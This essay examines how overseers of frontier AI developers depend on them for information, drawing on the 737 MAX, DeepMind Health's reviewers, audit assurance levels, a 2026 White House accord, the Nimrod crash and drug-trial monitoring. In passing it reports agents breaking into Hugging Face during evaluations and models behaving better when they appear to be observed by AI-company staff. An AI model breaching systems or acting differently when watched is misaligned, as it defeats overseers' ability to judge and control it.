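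Even an honest, sceptical overseer can make the same decisions if it depends on the developer for information. When all the evidence comes from the developer, the overseer may reach the developer's conclusion however hard it thinks. Rotating staff or banning job offers does not reduce this dependence. The overseer needs tests of its own, like Zero Energy, or a legal right to see what the company knows. Wei, Ezell and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, along with independent funding and stricter transparency and ethics rules.

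### Boeing employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

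The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. A fault in a single sensor could trigger it. MCAS contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development so that it would also work at low speeds. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The panel also thought that too few FAA specialists had worked on the aircraft and that some had limited experience.

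Conflicts of interest also played a part. Boeing paid the people who checked its designs for the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that congressional investigators later published, 39% of respondents reported potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected to a safety requirement for the MAX's rudder cables. Those specialists had the expertise and the information, so the failure there was a lack of independence. It is hard to tell from outside whether the managers wanted to please Boeing or had come to share its views.

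Even when the FAA had good information, it did not always act on it. After the first crash, it estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

A committee appointed by the transportation secretary disagreed with the critics of delegation. It concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's system was effective, and that the MAX would not have been safer if the FAA had done the delegated work itself. That is possible, since FAA engineers might have made the same assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. But this conclusion is hard to test, and it doesn't explain why certification engineers were unaware of such an important change.

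Congress kept delegation when it reformed the system in December 2020. The law requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf and lets it fine companies whose managers interfere with them. Developers of frontier AI also test their own products, but no agency approves their testers, and AI evaluation has nothing like aviation's detailed technical standards.

### The case for hiring from industry

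Keeping the overseer at a greater distance from the industry, the usual remedy for capture, might have made things worse in the MAX case. The FAA's certification engineers needed to know more about Boeing's software, and someone who had designed flight controls would have been more likely to ask whether MCAS had changed since the first safety analysis. An agency that refused to hire such people would have depended even more on Boeing's account.

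Doing all the work in-house is also expensive. In 2019, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told Congress that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Governments that test AI models face a smaller task, because there are only a few frontier developers, but they are starting with much smaller teams.

Conflict rules can still be useful despite this argument. An evaluator who came from OpenAI could spend her first year on Anthropic's or Google's models, where her knowledge of training would still be useful. Christiano's withdrawal from all government model evaluations shows how much a small team can lose under a wider restriction. Former developers also tend to share assumptions about which dangers are realistic, so a testing team needs some virologists and security specialists who have never worked for an AI company.

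## Outside advisers, ethics councils and auditors

An overseer that can't recruit a specialist can sometimes hire one for a few weeks. A committee without a virologist, for instance, could pay one to read a biology evaluation before a vote. But outside advice adds little if the adviser depends on the developer too, and advisers described as "independent" work under very different arrangements.

### Four questions about an adviser

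An overseer can get a fair idea of an adviser's independence by asking four questions:

- Who chooses the adviser? A developer can pick someone it expects to be lenient.
- Who pays? An adviser who hopes for more work has a reason not to upset the client.
- What may the adviser see? Someone who gets only the finished report can check its reasoning, but can't tell whether it leaves out a bad result.
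- Who receives the advice? If it goes only to managers, they can ignore it without telling anyone.

The choice of adviser matters even if every candidate is honest. Suppose each firm catches a serious fault 80% of the time, independently of the others. If a developer privately commissions three firms and passes on only the most favourable report, the overseer learns of the fault only when all three catch it, which happens about 51% of the time.

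An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it can matter a lot who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories there hired their own auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors found 7% of plants over the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them from a common fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and their factories went on to pollute less. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Factory pollution is also much easier to remeasure than the safety of an AI model.

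Outside experts do different jobs depending on who receives their work. An adviser to management reports to executives, an adviser to the overseer reports to a board committee or a trust, and an auditor reports to people outside the company, such as regulators or the public. Advice that management commissioned for itself may not answer the overseer's questions.

### Advisers at OpenAI and Anthropic

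The table applies the four questions to an example of each kind of arrangement. In May 2024, OpenAI said it would retain two former officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin, to support its new safety committee. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The California Attorney General gained the right to hire experts when OpenAI restructured that October.

| | Joyce and Carlin | METR's 2025 review | Attorney general's experts |
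|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | OpenAI | Anthropic | The attorney general |
| Who pays | OpenAI | METR's donors | The OpenAI Foundation |
| What they see | Not announced | Drafts with and without redactions | All facts material to the transaction |
| Who receives the advice | The safety committee | Anthropic and the public | The attorney general |

Joyce had been the National Security Agency's head of cybersecurity, and Carlin had run the Justice Department's national security division. Both knew a great deal about how foreign governments steal secrets. But Joyce already advised OpenAI on security, so the committee might have asked him to judge precautions he had recommended. The committee's members at the time included Altman, the head of security and four other senior technical staff, so management would have heard any criticism as soon as the committee did.

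Anthropic's trustees must now approve the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, which gives an overseer some control over who reviews them. OpenAI also had outsiders review its safety work on gpt-oss, an open-weight release in August 2025, but it could reject their recommendations.

The attorney general's experts have the best answers to all four questions. The foundation must give 21 days' notice of certain transactions, and a notice that lacks material facts doesn't count as filed. The attorney general can ask for more information and charge the foundation for the experts' reasonable costs.

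The foundation has to pay for an expert only for a short list of transactions, which covers a change of control or mission, changes to the foundation's special shares, and a move of either headquarters out of California. It would not have to pay for advice if OpenAI wanted to release a model with Critical cyber capabilities or weaken the safety committee. Senior company staff also meet the office at least quarterly, but the agreement doesn't require the foundation to pay for a specialist to help the office prepare its questions.

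### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, set up a health division in 2016 and appointed nine outsiders to review its work. The division's main product was Streams, an app that warned hospital staff when blood tests suggested a kidney injury. DeepMind had obtained the records of 1.6 million patients from the Royal Free, a London hospital trust.

DeepMind chose the members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), though its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman said he hadn't known any of them beforehand and had looked for people who could be angry and critical. The panel's other terms were unusually good. It had a £50,000 annual budget from the company, could hire anyone without the company's approval, and signed no non-disclosure agreement. It spent £59,315 in the first year, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its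 public perception*.

The reviewers used the money to buy expertise they lacked. Outside testers examined the data centre and tried to break into the Streams app and its web interface, and other specialists assessed how well the app suited its users. In its published reply, DeepMind Health said these audits had left the reviewers "highly reassured" about security. The audits thus let a panel led by a former member of parliament check a technical claim that it lacked the skills to test itself.

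The reviewers also commissioned a legal opinion on the Royal Free data. ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"* reports that the reviewers agreed that the original agreement lacked clarity but found no evidence that DeepMind had broken it, and that Britain's data protection regulator had just found the arrangement illegal. Both findings can be right, because a company can keep to an agreement that is unlawful. A director who saw only the reviewers' finding might have thought DeepMind had done nothing unlawful.

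The panel had no machine-learning researcher. This mattered little for Streams, which used a standard National Health Service formula rather than AI, but DeepMind was also training models to read eye scans. Quartz reported that the reviewers didn't seem entirely sure how the company used AI on health data, despite their access to its systems and staff. The panel could have hired someone to explain it, but being able to commission advice helps only if overseers notice what they don't understand.

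In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) set out 12 principles for judging the company, such as generating and sharing evidence that its products work. DeepMind Health would assess itself against them each year, and the reviewers would use its answers in their own analysis. This would have saved the reviewers time, but it would also have let the company give the first account of its own conduct. The reviewers were free to criticise the company but had no power to keep the panel going. It ended after Google announced in November 2018 that it was taking over the Streams team, so they never repeated the exercise.

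### Google's council of 2019

Google announced an eight-member advisory council on AI on 26 March 2019 and cancelled it on 4 April. Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reports that one invitee declined and Google employees petitioned against another. Walker (2019), writing for the company in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, said the council couldn't function as Google had wanted.

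According to *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019), the council would have met four times that year to discuss topics such as military uses of AI and algorithms that treat groups of people differently. If each meeting had lasted a day, the members would have spent a combined 32 working days on Google's entire AI programme.

Several of the council's members were AI researchers, so they could have asked how often a facial-recognition system misidentified people of different skin colours, and known whether the answer was plausible. But without access to the system and money for tests, they would have had to accept Google's figures. DeepMind Health's reviewers knew less about AI but were better able to check what the company told them.

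### What different levels of audit can find

Companies already let accountants examine their confidential records and report to shareholders. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants something similar for AI safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify developers' safety and security claims.

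They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still miss the danger. The company may have a more capable model that only its staff use, or may relax a filter the week after the audit. It may protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from within the company's own evaluations, so an audit of its released products would probably have missed that danger.

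Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust:

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor sees | What the audit can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; anything the company conceals |
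| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Test logs, incident records, complete safety cases and staff from several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs |
| 3. High | Years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | Most concealment | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
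| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Computing hardware too, with surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to cheat |

At level 1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. An overseer who relies on such an audit still defers indirectly to the developer on many points. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic among the first audits at this level.

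Level 2 would deal with some of the effects of framing, because auditors would rerun a sample of the company's tests and look for results it had left out. They would also interview staff to learn whether the company follows its written procedures. The researchers recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but only with significant investment.

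By their rough estimates, a level 1 audit would cost at least four times the annual budget of DeepMind Health's reviewers. The OpenAI Foundation could easily afford a $1 million audit. It would then choose the auditor, pay the bill and receive the full report.

Some of the paper's authors work at METR, Transluce and other organisations that developers might hire as auditors, so they have a stake in the idea. But the paper states plainly how little the cheaper audits can establish.

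### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

Six companies have now promised to hire auditors. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of these people.

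The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up his terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

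These dates leave little time for an audit. An auditor hired on the last day of December would have a month before the committee's target date, which might be enough for a level 1 audit of one model but not for anything deeper. The companies' minimum standards for their own controls are also due on 31 January, so until then an auditor may not know what standard to apply. If the committee meets on time, it may have little more than an audit plan to review.

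The companies will choose and pay their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and might gain from stricter qualifications, but the gap in the accord is real.

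An auditor who specialises in frontier developers will also have few possible clients, and so will rely heavily on each one. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which both collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. They propose that a public body supervise auditors and that, at level 3 and above, a source other than the audited company pay them.

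The accord's auditors report to a board committee, so in practice they will be advisers to the overseer. The public will depend on the companies to publish the auditors' findings. The audits could still help a committee without technical members if the committee asks which systems the auditors examined and which they left out. At OpenAI, the obvious recipient is the Safety and Security Committee, though it belongs to the foundation's board, not the company's.

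Legislation may eventually turn such promises into duties. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes state laws that prepare the way for auditors modelled on accounting firms. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed audit system could protect AI companies more than the public.

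### Can auditors keep up?

An audit of a frontier model can go out of date within days or weeks. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about four months after the wider release of GPT-5.6, so a long audit might end after the company had replaced the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking the parts of a company that change faster more often. Auditors would examine the company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, review each major release or incident when it happened, and monitor the behaviour of its public systems automatically. Each finding would lapse when the assumptions behind it stopped being true.

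There is also no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none, and that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. By that standard, a firm that knows only accounting controls couldn't audit a training run, and machine-learning researchers alone couldn't audit a company's security procedures.

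One solution is to combine specialists from different firms. Desai describes a new service that pairs an established type of security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. She thinks AI audits need both kinds of expertise, but neither qualifies someone to assess every part of a system.

A model's behaviour can also mislead an auditor. In August 2026, Transluce reported on tests that gave frontier models the same tasks but varied the user's apparent identity. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an auditor might still see better behaviour than an ordinary user would. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this was no longer visible in newer models.

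Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it is unlikely to detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use can't reveal a new problem before it happens. Both have a point, so an auditor would probably need records of ordinary use as well as tests designed to provoke rare failures.

Auditors and developers also disagree about what auditors may publish. Amodei has said Anthropic could redact proprietary or security-sensitive information from embedded evaluators' findings, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that redaction would be a political and commercial question rather than a technical one.

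The choice of a trustworthy auditor has become political. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded AI safety research. Such ties are a reason to get any second opinion from someone with a different background, though they don't prove that an evaluator's tests are wrong.

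### The Nimrod's independent adviser

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, concluded in the *Nimrod Review* (October 2009) that leaking fuel had probably met a hot pipe, and that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

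BAE Systems had prepared most of the safety case for the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's Nimrod team had another company, QinetiQ, as its independent adviser. On paper, this was a good arrangement because QinetiQ worked for the ministry rather than BAE, could read BAE's reports, and advised the people who had to accept them.

Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had not read the reports. It sent a poorly briefed representative to the meeting where the ministry was to accept BAE's work, and its staff asked no intelligent questions there. QinetiQ later endorsed the work anyway. BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and had given the ministry the misleading impression that the job was finished.

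QinetiQ had engineers who could have assessed the hazards, and even a non-engineer could have seen that most of the entries were incomplete. The ministry's team relied on QinetiQ's endorsement, but QinetiQ had relied on BAE's word, so its endorsement added almost no evidence. Many of those involved also assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

Haddon-Cave also criticised QinetiQ for never clarifying its role. An AI overseer can guard against this by writing the adviser's tasks into the contract and asking the adviser to list the records it read, the tests it repeated and the claims it took on trust. Even a committee with no technical members can check whether that list is complete. It can also ask the adviser to name the weakest part of the developer's case, which is hard to do convincingly without having read the case.

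### Monitoring committees in drug trials

In medicine, some overseers see the evidence before the company can interpret it for them. Many large drug trials have a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and at least one statistician who look at the results while the trial is running. If patients on the drug are dying more often, the committee can recommend that the sponsor stop the trial.

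The sponsor, often the drug's manufacturer, usually chooses and pays the committee. But ideally a statistician independent of the sponsor compares the treatment groups and presents the results to the committee in a closed session. The sponsor's staff don't see the comparison, so they can't soften it or choose which parts to show. American regulators recommended this separation in guidance published in 2006.

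A committee also usually agrees in advance how strong the evidence must be before it recommends stopping, so that it is less likely to mistake chance for a real effect. If it looked at the results of a useless drug five times and acted whenever they passed the usual 5% test, it would be wrong about 14% of the time.

Such a committee can overturn a belief that is common among experts, as one did in a trial from the late 1980s. Many American doctors were giving the drugs encainide and flecainide to people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because they believed this prevented sudden death. In April 1989, the trial's monitoring committee recommended stopping both drugs. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The US government funded the trial, however, so the committee faced less commercial pressure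 than many do.

Merck's 1999 trial of the painkiller Vioxx had a weaker arrangement, in which a Merck statistician prepared the monitoring committee's analyses, according to documents from later lawsuits. The committee noticed more heart problems among patients taking Vioxx but let the trial continue, and Merck sold the drug until 2004. An outside statistician might not have changed the committee's decision, but would have given it an analysis independent of Merck.

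A frontier developer could adopt a similar procedure, in which an outside analyst receives the records of each evaluation and presents the results privately to the safety committee before managers recommend a release. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI has part of this design, because the committee will receive the pilot's complete findings.

The analyst would have a harder job than a trial statistician, who compares two randomly chosen groups on an agreed outcome. AI developers often change their tests as they go, and the staff who run them see the scores immediately. The analyst would therefore need the records of abandoned runs as well as the final results.
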